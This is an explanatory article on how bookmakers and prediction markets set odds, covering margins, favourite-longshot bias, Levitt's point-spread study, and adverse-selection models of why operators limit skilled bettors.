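# How Bookmakers and Prediction Markets Set Odds and Treat Skilled Bettors

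## What odds and market prices are, and who takes the other side of a bet

A bet is an agreement between two parties to exchange money depending on the outcome of an uncertain event, such as a football match, an election or a central bank's next decision on interest rates. Betting businesses differ most in who pays the winner. A bookmaker (in the United States, a sportsbook) is a firm that posts odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets. Participants in betting exchanges and prediction markets trade with each other, and the operator charges them fees.

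A customer who judges matches better than the bookmaker takes money from the bookmaker, and many bookmakers respond by limiting how much such customers may stake. On an open market, the same person's profit comes from other participants, and the operator collects its fees regardless. The difference also matters to people who never bet but read odds and market prices as forecasts. Kalshi, a large American prediction market, has claimed that 70% of visitors to its site look at the prices without trading, according to *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026), an industry survey for the American Institute for Boys and Men.

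### Odds, implied probability and the margin

Decimal odds of 3.00 mean that a winning $1 bet returns $3.00 including the stake, for a profit of $2.00. British and Irish bookmakers usually write the same odds as the fraction 2/1, which is the profit divided by the stake. Positive American odds give the profit on a $100 bet, and negative odds give the stake needed to win $100. In *Basics of Betting Markets*, the economist Karl Whelan (2026) uses the example of a baseball game with odds of +104 on Toronto, or 2.04 in decimal form, and −122 on Baltimore, or 1.82.

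Someone who repeatedly bets $1 at decimal odds D and wins a fraction f of the bets gets back f × D dollars per bet on average. They break even when f = 1/D, which is called the implied probability. At odds of 3.00 it is 33.3%, and at 1.25 it is 80%.

A bookmaker that put a team's chances at 50% and wanted no profit would offer odds of 2.00. In practice it offers less, and in a sport without draws it might offer 1.91 on each of two evenly matched teams. Each price has an implied probability of 1/1.91, or 52.4%, and the two add up to 104.7%. The true probabilities add up to 100%, because one team must win. The extra 4.7 points are the margin, or overround. Dividing each implied probability by the total removes the margin, which here gives 52.4/104.7, or 50%, for each team.

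The margin is slightly larger than the average bettor's loss. Someone who picks a side at random wins half the time and gets back 0.5 × 1.91, or 95.5 cents, for each dollar staked. The loss is 4.5%, which is one minus the inverse of the total of the implied probabilities (1 − 1/1.047). In *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, Whelan uses "margin" for this expected loss and says that many online calculators confuse it with the surplus over 100%. The two figures are close when the surplus is 4.7%, but when the implied probabilities add up to 150%, the surplus is 50% and the expected loss is 33%.

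The same steps work for three outcomes. In his lectures, Whelan uses the example of Tottenham's match against Aston Villa on January 10, 2026, when the bookmaker Paddy Power offered 2.625 on Tottenham, 3.40 on the draw and 2.50 on Villa. The implied probabilities are 38.1%, 29.4% and 40.0%, which add up to 107.5%. Dividing each by that total gives 35.4%, 27.4% and 37.2%. A bettor with no special insight should expect to lose 7% of the stake.

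Expected losses compound when a customer combines several bets into a parlay (in Britain, an accumulator), which pays only if every bet wins. A parlay of five bets at odds of 1.91, each with an even chance of winning, returns on average 0.955 to the fifth power, or about 79 cents per dollar staked, so the expected loss grows from 4.5% to more than 20%. Bookmakers promote parlays heavily. In New Jersey, by Whelan's figures, they keep 18.7% of the money staked on parlays and 4.7% of the money staked on other bets.

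Dividing by the total gives the right probabilities only if the bookmaker has applied the same percentage margin to every outcome, and often it has not. In favourite-longshot bias, bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) lose more per unit staked than bets on likely ones (favourites). Suppose a bookmaker offers 8.00 on a team with a 10% chance and 1.08 on an opponent with a 90% chance. On average, a bet on the longshot loses 20% and a bet on the favourite loses about 3%. Someone who knew only the odds would calculate an 11.9% chance for the longshot, which is too high, and an expected loss of 4.8%, which is far below the average of the two real losses.

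The pattern is common but not universal. *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets* finds higher average losses in soccer and tennis than the standard calculation gives. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* finds a strong bias in 150,000 soccer bets on home wins, draws and away wins, but none in Asian handicap bets on the same games. An Asian handicap gives the weaker team a head start in goals, which makes the two sides closer to even. The customers for these bets pay close attention to price.

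Statisticians have other ways of removing the margin. Shin's method assumes that a bookmaker faces some uninformed bettors and some with inside information, and solves for the share of insiders that would produce the odds on offer. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) applies it to ten seasons of Spain's top football league, where it tends to give draws a lower probability than simple division does, and likely winners a higher one. Another method raises all the implied probabilities to the same power so that they add up to 100%. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) describes both methods. The choice of method makes no difference when two teams are evenly matched.

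### Contracts that pay a dollar

Prediction markets usually offer contracts instead of odds. An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this type "winner-take-all" in *Prediction Markets* (2004). On today's markets, prices range from 1 to 99 cents, and a trader can buy either Yes or No.

Suppose a Yes contract that pays $1 if interest rates are cut this year costs 60 cents. If the chance of a cut is p, the contract is worth p dollars on average, so buying Yes at 60 cents makes money on average only if p is above 60%, and buying No at 40 cents only if p is below 60%. Traders who think Yes is too cheap buy it and push the price up, while those who think it is too expensive push the price down. This is why 60 cents can be read as a 60% chance, which is equivalent to decimal odds of 1.67 (1/0.60). The reading is provisional because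 fees move the break-even point and because, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn, the expectation implied by the market price can differ from traders' own expectations.

A trader can sell before the event happens. On the morning of September 10, 2024, Kamala Harris's chance of winning the US presidential election was about 46% on Polymarket, the largest prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. After that evening's debate, it rose to almost 50%. Someone who had bought at 46 cents could have sold the next morning for a few cents' profit, regardless of who won in November.

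### Who takes the other side

A bookmaker takes the other side of its customers' bets. A customer who stakes $100 on a team at odds of 1.91 either loses the $100 to the bookmaker or wins $91 from it. The bookmaker accepts the bet at once, without waiting for someone to bet on the opponent. Its revenue is the amount customers stake minus the amount it pays out. On evenly matched games at 1.91, it keeps an average of $4.50 of every $100 staked by customers who guess, but loses about $5 per $100 to a customer who picks the winner 55% of the time.

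On a betting exchange, another customer takes the other side of a bet. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gives the example of a match between Germany and Italy on Betfair, the largest exchange. Jim "backs" Italy, betting £1 at odds of 4.3 that it will win. Alice, who offered those odds, "lays" Italy, betting that it won't. Betfair takes £1 from Jim and £3.30 from Alice and holds the £4.30 until the match is over. If Italy wins, Jim gets all of it; if not, Alice does. Betfair loses nothing whatever the result, and it takes a commission on the winner's profit, typically 2% in recent years, which comes to about 7p from Jim or 2p from Alice.

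A prediction market does the same with contracts. The buyer of Yes at 60 cents and the buyer of No at 40 cents together put up the dollar that one of them will collect, and the operator charges a fee on the trade. In Kalshi's market on US gas prices, Gerlacher and Cohen found fees of 7 cents to $1.75 per 100 contracts for traders who accept a price already on offer, and lower fees for those who post a price and wait. Fees are highest for contracts at 50 cents. A trader who accepts that price pays 51.75 cents including the fee, and so must win 51.75% of the time to break even, slightly less than the 52.4% needed at odds of 1.91.

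On a prediction market, a professional often takes the other side of a bet. Trading firms such as Susquehanna and Jump Trading post many of the prices that ordinary users accept. Kalshi also has its own trading arm, which one of its founders says gets no inside information or special treatment from the exchange. Chernikova (2026) reported in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* that Kalshi counted 822 institutional accounts that had traded by October 2026, up from 312 in April. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told her that some of these institutions trade against small traders who overpay for longshots, and so profit from favourite-longshot bias.

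An open market, unlike a bookmaker, also depends on traders to post prices that others will accept. If nobody does, no trade happens and the operator earns no fee.

### Skilled, recreational and insider bettors

To make money, a bettor has to win more often than the odds imply. Winning most bets is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone who backs favourites at 1.25 and wins three bets in four loses money, because they get back 0.75 × 1.25, or about 94 cents, for each dollar staked. Backing outsiders at 5.00 and winning only one bet in four makes a 25% profit on the money staked.

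Small differences in odds can matter as much as the forecast. A bettor who picks the winner of evenly matched games 52% of the time loses 0.7% of the money staked if the odds are 1.91 but makes 1.4% if they are 1.95. Comparing several bookmakers and taking the longest odds can therefore turn a loss into a profit, with no better knowledge of the sport.

A skilled bettor is someone whose bets have a positive expected profit at the odds on offer. The advantage may come from a good statistical model, acting on news before the price moves, comparing prices, or private information. A recreational bettor bets for enjoyment and has an expected loss. Recreational bettors can win for weeks by luck, and skilled bettors can lose for weeks, so an operator cannot tell them apart from a few results.

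An insider has private knowledge of the outcome or some influence over it. A team doctor who knows that the star striker will not play is an insider, and so is the striker. Insiders raise questions of fairness and law that a clever modeller does not, but both cause the same kind of loss to whoever holds the other side of the bet, because both accept a price they know is wrong.

### From Iowa to Kalshi

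Open markets are much newer than bookmaking. The University of Iowa ran one on the 1988 US presidential election, and its prices predicted the vote shares better than the polls did. It grew into the Iowa Electronic Markets. Betfair opened in Britain in 2000. Polymarket started in 2020, the same year the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, licensed Kalshi. Kalshi opened for trading in 2021, and in 2024 it won a court case against the regulator that allowed it to offer contracts on elections.

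Trading has grown very fast since then. Kalshi and Polymarket together traded $0.8 billion in July 2024 and $53 billion in July 2026, according to Radde's Pew Research Center analysis, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). The venture investor a16z crypto put trading on all prediction markets at $123.6 billion in October 2026, a figure that comes from Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). This total counts every contract at its $1 face value, even if the buyer paid five cents for it. Traders paid $22.7 billion in cash, which is the better number to compare with a bookmaker's stakes. Operators collected $647 million in fees, or about 2.9% of the cash.

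Most of this trading is on sport, where bookmakers and open markets now compete for bets on the same games. Chernikova reported that sports contracts and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while finance and economics together made up less than 1%. Parlays alone accounted for about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion that Kalshi traded in the third quarter, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (2026).

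In 2004, when betting exchanges were still new, the economist Steven Levitt published a paper titled *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* A market maker in shares mainly tries to match buyers with sellers. Levitt observed that bookmakers instead announce a price, change it little and take large positions on the result of the game. This is puzzling because a bookmaker could charge its customers for betting against each other instead of betting against them itself.

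## How bookmakers set their odds

Levitt concluded that bookmakers earn more by betting against their customers than they would by matching customers' bets with each other. Following a price from the first estimate to the last change before the game shows why.

### From an estimate to a price

A bookmaker estimates the probability that a bet will win, then builds its profit into the odds. Whelan (2026), in *The Book Balancing Myth*, writes the rule as D = (1 − m)/p, where D is the decimal odds, p is the estimated probability and m is the share of each stake that the bookmaker wants to keep on average. If p is 50% and m is 4.5%, the odds are 0.955/0.5, or 1.91.

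A bookmaker's probability estimate can come from a statistical model, from traders who know the sport, or from another firm. Bookmakers often copy other firms' prices. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) examines the records of bookmakers charged by New York prosecutors and finds that their prices closely followed those of the distant legal market. Some firms buy their estimates. *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) describes how Pinnacle, a low-margin bookmaker that accepts skilled bettors, sells its probabilities to the retail bookmakers that serve the general public in Europe.

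In American football and basketball, bookmakers usually offer bets on a point spread, which gives the weaker team a head start. If the home team is a three-point favourite, a bet on it wins only if the team "covers" the spread by winning by more than three points. A bet on the visitors wins if they lose by less than three or win outright, and bets on either side are refunded if the home team wins by exactly three. Customers risk $110 to win $100 on either side, which is the same as odds of 1.91. The bookmaker keeps these odds fixed and moves the spread, so it has to estimate the spread that gives each side an even chance.

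Bookmakers then adjust the price as the game approaches. In the National Football League (NFL), according to Humphreys (2010) in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, the opening point spreads appear on Sunday evening or Monday morning, and bookmakers change some of them during the week as they learn about injuries and the weather and see which side customers are betting on. In his data for 2005 to 2008, the point spread ended the week where it began in 28% of games. Levitt's figures for 2001 show an average of 1.4 changes per game in the last five days, and 85% of the changes were half a point, the smallest possible step. Some bookmakers now change their odds far more often.

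Moving a price is risky because the bets already accepted stand at the old one. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on a three-point favourite, raises the point spread to five, and then takes bets on the underdog. If the favourite wins by four, both groups of customers win. Paul and Weinbach (2008), in *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market*, point out that this risk can stop a bookmaker from fully correcting a mistake. The same thing can happen with ordinary odds. Montone (2015), in *Optimal Pricing in the Online Betting Market*, finds that when bets arrive in an unexpected pattern, a bookmaker that dislikes risk changes its odds enough to create arbitrage opportunities, which are combinations of bets that make money whatever the result.

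### Equal payouts or the highest expected profit

Many people, including a good number of economists, have believed that bookmakers adjust their odds to balance the money on the two sides. Whelan illustrates the idea with a tennis match on which customers have staked €800 on Sabalenka and €200 on Raducanu. To pay out €950 whoever wins, the bookmaker must set odds of 950/800, or 1.19, on Sabalenka and 950/200, or 4.75, on Raducanu. It keeps €50 either way and needs no opinion about tennis, because the odds depend only on the stakes. In practice, bets arrive one at a time at odds already on offer, so the bookmaker could only approach this position by cutting the odds on whichever player was attracting too much money.

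With a point spread, the book is balanced when bettors stake equal money on both teams. Humphreys calculates that a bookmaker is sure of a profit only if each team attracts between 47.6% and 52.4% of the money.

A bookmaker that wants the highest expected profit can accept more money on one side of a game than the other. It will lose heavily on some games and win heavily on others, and its profit depends on setting prices that are, on average, at least fair to itself. This requires forecasting skill, which balancing the money on each side does not.

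Bookmakers' statements and financial records fit the second description much better. Jay Kornegay, a Las Vegas bookmaker whom Whelan quotes, called balancing every game an urban legend and said his aim was to "put ourselves in the best possible position to win". One of the illegal bookmakers in Strumpf's records won or lost $100,000 a day while taking about $500,000 in bets. A firm with balanced books would make a steady profit, but the weekly figures that legal sportsbooks in New York State must publish show profit rates that swing widely. BetMGM lost money there in one week of October 2024.

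Customers' preferences would make it hard for a bookmaker to balance its bets so that it paid out the same amount whatever the result. Before the 2026 Six Nations rugby championship, bets on Wales at 200/1 were more popular than bets on Ireland at 15/2. If more money was also staked on Wales, a bookmaker would have had to offer shorter odds on Wales than on Ireland to make the payouts equal.

### Levitt's season of football picks

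Testing the two accounts properly requires data on how much customers bet on each side, which bookmakers seldom disclose. Levitt instead used picks from a contest that an online sportsbook ran during the 2001–02 NFL season. He first described the contest in a working paper, *How Do Markets Function?* (2002). Each of the 285 entrants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the point spread for 17 weeks. The entrant with the most correct picks took 60% of the $71,250 pool. Levitt's data contain 19,770 picks on 242 games.

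The picks were far from balanced. The more popular team received between 50% and 55% of the picks in only a fifth of the games, compared with nearly two-thirds if entrants had chosen at random. In almost half of the games, one team received at least two-thirds of the picks.

The imbalance was also easy to predict. Entrants liked favourites, especially favourites playing away from home. A bookmaker that wanted balance could have raised the point spread on visiting favourites until half of its customers gave up on them. Instead, it set point spreads at which the popular teams covered slightly less than half the time:

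| Type of team | Share of the picks in its games | Picks on it that won |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting favourite | 68.2% | 47.8% |
| Home favourite | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% |

One season is a small sample, so Levitt also looked at the results of 4,793 games over 21 seasons. Favourites covered the spread in 48.2% of their games, and visiting favourites in 46.7% of theirs.

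Shading means setting a price slightly against the side that customers prefer. Suppose 100 customers each risk $110 to win $100, with 63 on the favourite and 37 on the underdog. If the favourite covers, the bookmaker collects $4,070 and pays out $6,300, a loss of $2,230. If it doesn't, the bookmaker collects $6,930 and pays out $3,700, a gain of $3,230. When the point spread is fair, each result happens half the time and the average profit is $500, the same as if the bets were evenly split. If the bookmaker raises the point spread slightly, so that the favourite covers only 48% of the time, and customers don't change their bets, the average profit rises to $609.

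The risk matters little to a bookmaker that takes bets on many games. Levitt calculated that over a season of about 250 games like this one, the bookmaker would lose money less than once in a hundred seasons.

Bookmakers can shade the point spread only so far, however, because each increase makes the underdog a better bet. Once underdogs cover more than 52.4% of the time, anyone can make money by betting on all of them. Levitt thought bookmakers had gone about as far as they could. They had gone slightly further with visiting favourites, since betting against all of them for 21 seasons would have made a small profit.

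Levitt estimated that, over the whole contest, shading would reduce customers' success rate from 50% to 49.45%. This would raise the bookmaker's profit per $100 that customers try to win by 23%, from $5.00 to $6.16. The estimate assumes that a team's popularity does not help predict its chances beyond whether it is a favourite and where it is playing. The entrants' picks actually won 50.1% of the time, so if they had been real bets, the bookmaker would have earned slightly less than from a balanced book. The gap between 49.45% and 50.1% may well be luck, as Levitt argued, but it means that he inferred the extra profit rather than observed it.

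Levitt also looked for entrants who could beat the bookmaker and found little sign of any. The final scores looked like coin tosses, and success in earlier weeks did not predict success in later ones. The test was weak, though. Only 100 entrants made picks in all 17 weeks, and Levitt filled in the missing picks with simulated coin tosses, which, as he acknowledged, makes skill harder to detect. Even over a complete set of 85 picks, luck gives the success rate a standard deviation of more than five percentage points, so a bettor who could win 55% of the time in the long run would often finish below 50%.

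Levitt concluded that bookmakers can take large positions because they forecast better than their customers. He suggested that financial markets work differently because a bookmaker can hire a few people who know football better than bettors do, while inside information and the difficulty of valuing companies may make it impossible for any one person to outguess the stock market. As support, he pointed to racing, where owners and trainers know a great deal about their animals that others don't. American racetracks mostly use pool betting, in which the winners share the stakes after the track takes its cut and the track bears no risk.

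### Tests with real betting shares

Levitt's study can be criticized for using contest picks instead of bets. Entrants had nothing extra at stake on any single game, and many football bettors risk more than the $250 entry fee every week. Paul and Weinbach (2007), in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, therefore collected the share of dollars that customers of a large online bookmaker bet on each side of all 256 games in the 2006–07 NFL season.

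Paul and Weinbach's results supported Levitt. A three-point favourite typically attracted 56% of the money at home and 72% away, and larger favourites attracted more. Customers also preferred to bet on total points going over the bookmaker's figure, probably because it is more fun to cheer for scoring. In the 103 games where at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog covered the spread 64% of the time. The bookmaker therefore usually won when betting was most lopsided, but 103 games is a small sample, and they note that backing home underdogs had lost a lot of money the season before.

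Their study of professional basketball had a different result. In 3,625 games over three seasons, 58% of bets at four online bookmakers were on the favourite, and visiting favourites were again especially popular. Yet underdogs covered the spread only 50.7% of the time, and bets against the public won about half the time, however lopsided the game. These bookmakers accepted unbalanced books without noticeably shading their prices.

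Humphreys used data from the same four bookmakers over four NFL seasons and found that the share of bets on the favourite fell outside the safe range in nine out of ten games. He then simulated the bookmakers' profits, assuming that bets on each side were of the same average size. At closing point spreads, they would have made 3.7%, 7.7%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the four seasons, which averages about half a percentage point more than the guaranteed 5% from balanced books. *The Sensitivity of Findings of Expected Bookmaker Profitability* (Krieger, Fodor and Stevenson, 2013) repeated Levitt's exercise with picks from a similar contest between 2004 and 2010, and found a far smaller increase in profit than Levitt had.

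The evidence from European soccer is also mixed. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, obtained a bookmaker's records of bets on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. Customers put more than 80% of the money on "over", but the odds were no worse on that side. Flepp and colleagues think bettors can compare prices too easily for shading to work. *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior*, however, reports systematic biases in the odds that European bookmakers offer on their own countries' national teams, as one would expect if bookmakers were taking advantage of patriotic customers.

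Every study that measured betting shares found unbalanced books, which is strong evidence that bookmakers don't set odds to balance their books. The evidence on shading is much less consistent. A bookmaker with a fair price and unbalanced books earns the same on average as one with balanced books, and several of the bookmakers studied seem to have earned little more than that.

### Why longshots cost more

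Levitt studied a market in which both sides of a bet have roughly even chances, and he took the bookmakers' commission as given. In bets on who will win, the chances can be very unequal, and the bookmaker can charge more for one outcome than for another. Hegarty, who worked for many years as a bookmaker, and Whelan explain how bookmakers decide what to charge for each outcome in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*.

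In one economic model, the bookmaker is an ordinary firm with some power over its prices, so it charges more to customers who care less about price. Better odds are a lower price. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures customers' sensitivity to price as the percentage by which the money they bet grows when the odds improve by 1%. The most profitable odds equal the zero-profit odds, at which the bookmaker would make nothing, multiplied by ε/(ε + 1). Customers with an elasticity of 19 get 95% of the zero-profit odds, and those with an elasticity of 4 get 80%.

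Hegarty and Whelan's main point is that disagreement among bettors is enough to make those who bet on longshots less sensitive to the odds. Suppose Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley, ignoring draws, and potential bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 70% and 90%, so they are right on average.

The break-even odds on City are 1/0.8, or 1.25. The most optimistic City supporter thinks the chance is 90% and would accept odds as low as 1/0.9, or 1.11, which is one-ninth less. The break-even odds on Burnley are 1/0.2, or 5.00. The most optimistic Burnley supporter thinks the chance is 30% and would accept odds as low as 1/0.3, or 3.33, which is a third less. Both overestimate their team's chance by ten percentage points, but ten points is a much larger share of a small probability.

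If the bookmaker cut the break-even odds on both teams by 10%, the share of potential bettors willing to back City would fall from 50% to 6%, while the share willing to back Burnley would fall only to 39%.

The bookmaker would not cut its odds all the way to 1.11 and 3.33, because then hardly anyone would bet. In *The Economics of How Bookmakers Set Odds*, Whelan explains that a bookmaker with no other costs does best by offering the geometric average (the square root of the product) of the break-even odds and the lowest odds the keenest optimist would accept. This gives 1.18 for City and 4.08 for Burnley, so City's backers lose 6% of their stakes on average and Burnley's lose 18%. This is favourite-longshot bias, and it appears even though nobody in the example loves risk and the public is right on average.

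The example also shows that the most profitable odds can leave the book far from balanced. If there are 1,000 potential bettors with $1 each, 257 of them back City at 1.18 and 275 back Burnley at 4.08. The bookmaker makes about $230 if City win and loses about $590 if Burnley do. Since City have an 80% chance of winning, the bookmaker's average profit is $65.

Competition would remove the bias. If one bookmaker kept 18% on Burnley, a rival could take its customers by offering slightly better odds, and bookmakers would keep undercutting each other until every bet carried the same small profit. So the model applies only where price competition is weak. Hegarty and Whelan argue that this describes retail bookmaking, even though dozens of firms advertise against each other, because customers who pick out the best odds can bet very little. Convenience also weakens competition. According to Whelan,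 the typical American sports bettor has two accounts, and only 31% look for the best odds.

The model can be tested on soccer, where a draw is a third possible result. When two teams are equal, bettors who disagree about which will win tend to agree about the chance of a draw, so the bookmaker should charge less for draws than for other bets with similar chances. When one team is much stronger, almost everyone agrees that the outsider won't win, but they disagree about whether it can draw, so the draw should be the more expensive bet. A theory that people simply enjoy long odds would not predict this pattern.

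*Applications of the Monopoly Model* (Whelan, 2026) uses data on 151,683 matches in 22 European leagues between 2005 and 2025. Losses on longshots were much higher than on favourites, and losses on draws closely followed the pattern the model predicted. In an earlier version of the test, with 84,230 matches, Hegarty and Whelan assumed that the most optimistic bettors overestimate the favourite's chance by six percentage points. They chose this figure to match the average margin, not the losses on particular bets. Real losses were somewhat higher than the model predicted on longshots and somewhat lower on favourites.

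Asian handicap bets showed no bias on the same matches, which supports the role of competition. The comparison is imperfect, though, because handicaps remove most of the extreme longshots and the two kinds of bet attract different customers. In another paper, Whelan shows that risk aversion could also explain the bias, since competing bookmakers who disliked risk would offer worse odds on longshots. But such bookmakers would not leave their books as lopsided as the betting records show them to be.

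The model also helps explain which bets bookmakers advertise. Bookmakers earn the most on unlikely outcomes, but only so many matches have a hopeless outsider, so they create longshots by combining bets or offering odds on details such as who will score first. Most people already know they can bet on the winner of the Super Bowl, so advertising does more for bets they haven't heard of, which also have higher profit rates.

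### A selling price, not a forecast

In the City example, the bookmaker knows that City's true chance is 80%. Someone who sees only its odds of 1.18 and 4.08 and removes the margin in the usual way gets 77.6% for City and 22.4% for Burnley. The difference arises because the bookmaker has chosen odds that reflect what its customers will pay, not because its forecast is wrong.

Odds can therefore reflect a very good forecast but still differ from it. The distortion is small when both sides have similar chances, and largest for extreme longshots at bookmakers whose customers don't shop around. Humphreys found that NFL point spreads were unbiased predictors of the score difference in nearly all of his tests, even though the betting on most games was lopsided. *Forecasting soccer matches with betting odds* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2025) finds that Asian handicap odds give efficient forecasts, while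 odds on home wins, draws and away wins for the same matches do not.

Customers can sometimes profit when a price differs from the forecast, but not always, since both bets in the City example lose money. When a bookmaker shades a point spread, it makes the unpopular side better than a fair bet, and Paul and Weinbach ask why skilled bettors don't bet on that side until the bias disappears. They suggest two reasons. One is that game results vary so much that even a good strategy can lose for a whole season and use up a bettor's money. The other is that the bookmaker can refuse any bet, and it sets lower limits for customers it suspects of being well informed.

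## Why a posted price loses money to better-informed bettors

A bookmaker sets lower limits for well-informed customers because a handful of them can cancel out the profit it makes from everyone else. Suppose it offers odds of 1.91 on both teams in a game, and 100 recreational bettors stake $25 each. They lose 4.5% on average, so the bookmaker expects to make $112.50. Two skilled bettors who pick the winner 55% of the time then stake $1,000 each. They gain 5.05% on average (0.55 × 1.91 − 1), so the bookmaker expects to lose $101 to them. That leaves an expected profit of $11.50 on $4,500 in bets. A third skilled bettor staking $1,000 would turn it into an expected loss of $39.

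A bookmaker can lose money to better-informed bettors even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose it rates every game as even, but the home team has a 55% chance in half of the games and a 45% chance in the other half. Someone who guesses is on the right side as often as the wrong side, so the errors cancel out. A skilled bettor backs the home team when its chance is 55% and the visitors when it is 45%, and so wins 55% of the time. At odds of 1.91, a bettor breaks even by winning 52.4% of the time, so the bookmaker loses money to the skilled bettor on average. Its margin absorbs only smaller errors.

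Economists call this adverse selection. A posted price attracts people who know it is wrong, and whoever posted it loses money to them. Traders on open markets face the same problem. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and the contract settled at No. Anyone whose offer to buy Yes at 70 cents was still open when the students started trading lost the full 70 cents.

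### The break-even spread

In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (1985), Glosten and Milgrom calculated how far apart a dealer's buying and selling prices must be to cover such losses. Their dealer trades shares, has no costs, and faces enough competition to push its expected profit to zero. Customers arrive one at a time, and the dealer can't tell which of them know more than it does. Glosten and Milgrom call the better-informed customers insiders, but add that they may simply be good at analysing public information.

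The same calculation works for an event contract, which pays $1 or nothing. Suppose the event has a 50% chance, a share m of orders comes from people who know the result, and everyone else buys or sells at random. Informed people buy when the event will happen and sell when it won't, so they also place a share m of the buy orders.

Let A be the price at which the dealer sells. On each sale to an informed buyer, the dealer receives A and later pays out $1, so it loses 1 − A. On each sale to anyone else, it pays out $1 half the time, so it gains A − 0.5 on average. It breaks even when the losses equal the gains:

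m(1 − A) = (1 − m)(A − 0.5)

The solution is A = (1 + m)/2. The same reasoning gives a buying price of (1 − m)/2, so the spread is m.

If 10% of orders are informed, the dealer sells at 55 cents and buys at 45. Out of 100 buyers at 55 cents, ten know that the event will happen and gain 45 cents each, or $4.50 in total. The other 90 lose an average of five cents each, which is also $4.50. The dealer makes nothing, and the uninformed customers' losses cover the informed customers' gains. For a bookmaker, charging 55 cents for either side means odds of 1.82 and a margin of 10%.

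Now suppose that half of the informed buyers leave. Five of the remaining 95 orders, or 5.3%, are informed, so the break-even prices become 52.6 and 47.4 cents. The average cost to an uninformed buyer falls from five cents to 2.6. A dealer without competitors could instead keep its prices at 55 and 45 cents. It would lose $2.25 to the five informed buyers, gain $4.50 from the other 90, and keep the difference. Whether ordinary customers benefit when a firm excludes informed ones therefore depends on competition.

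People who know the result cost a bookmaker much more per dollar staked than people who are merely good at forecasting. If everyone else is guessing, a bookmaker offering odds of 1.91 with no other costs breaks even when 4.7% of the money comes from people who know the result, or when 47% comes from people who win 55% of their bets. Someone who knew the result of one bet in ten and guessed the rest would also win 55% of the time, so $10 from a 55% bettor costs the bookmaker as much as $1 from an insider and $9 from people who guess. But skilled bettors stake far more than recreational ones, and in the example at the start of this section, two of them supplied 44% of the money.

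### What each order reveals

A dealer also learns from its customers' orders. If 10% of orders are informed, a customer's purchase raises the dealer's estimate of the event's probability from 50% to 55%. The dealer charged 55 cents for that purchase, because its break-even selling price accounts for the information in the order. Its next prices are 50 and 60 cents, because a customer's sale would return the estimate to 50% and another purchase would raise it to 60%. After ten more purchases than sales, the estimate is 88%.

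More informed trading widens the spread but corrects the price faster. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that doubling the share of informed traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at any given estimate, and cuts by about three quarters the time the price takes to absorb nearly all of the private information.

Every order in their model is the same size, whereas Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) examines how much an insider should trade. One insider knows what a share is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell random amounts for unrelated reasons. Market makers see only the total of all orders. When buying exceeds selling, they raise the price in proportion to the excess, because some of the buying may come from the insider. The change in price caused by an order of a given size is called its price impact.

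Suppose the market makers value the share at $50 with a standard deviation of $1, and the noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Net buying of 1,000 shares then raises the price by 50 cents. An insider who knows the share is worth $51 does best to buy 1,000 shares, paying $50.50 each on average and making $500. Buying more would raise the price of the whole order. With one round of trading, the insider closes half of the gap between the price and the true value. With many rounds, they trade gradually, and the price reaches the true value by the end.

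The noise traders' losses fund the insider's profit, and their orders hide the insider's. If noise traders trade twice as much, each order moves the price half as far, so the insider trades twice as much and makes $1,000. The price stays just as accurate. Similarly, a skilled bettor can stake the most in markets with many recreational bettors before the price moves.

### Shin's bookmaker

The economist Hyun Song Shin applied similar reasoning to bookmakers in the early 1990s. In the model in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Shin, 1992), a share z of the money bet on a horse race comes from insiders who know the winner. Each of the other bettors is certain that a particular horse will win, and the share of them who back each horse equals its true chance of winning.

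Insiders are most dangerous to this bookmaker when a longshot wins. For example, in a two-horse race with chances of 90% and 10%, suppose insiders supply 2% of the money and always back the winner. When the favourite wins, ordinary bettors have staked 88.2% of the money on it, so insiders hold about one-fiftieth of the winning bets. When the longshot wins, ordinary bettors have staked only 9.8% on it, so insiders hold about a sixth of the winning bets, at much longer odds.

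The bookmaker therefore cuts the odds on longshots most. Without insiders, it would break even at odds of 1.11 on the favourite and 10.00 on the longshot. With insiders, the model's break-even odds are about 1.10 and 9.12, so the favourite's backers lose 1% on average and the longshot's backers lose 9%.

The margin also has to grow with the number of runners. If all the horses have equal chances, the margin is the share of insiders, z, multiplied by one less than the number of horses. With 2% insiders, the margin is 2% for two horses, as in the Glosten–Milgrom calculation, and 18% for ten.

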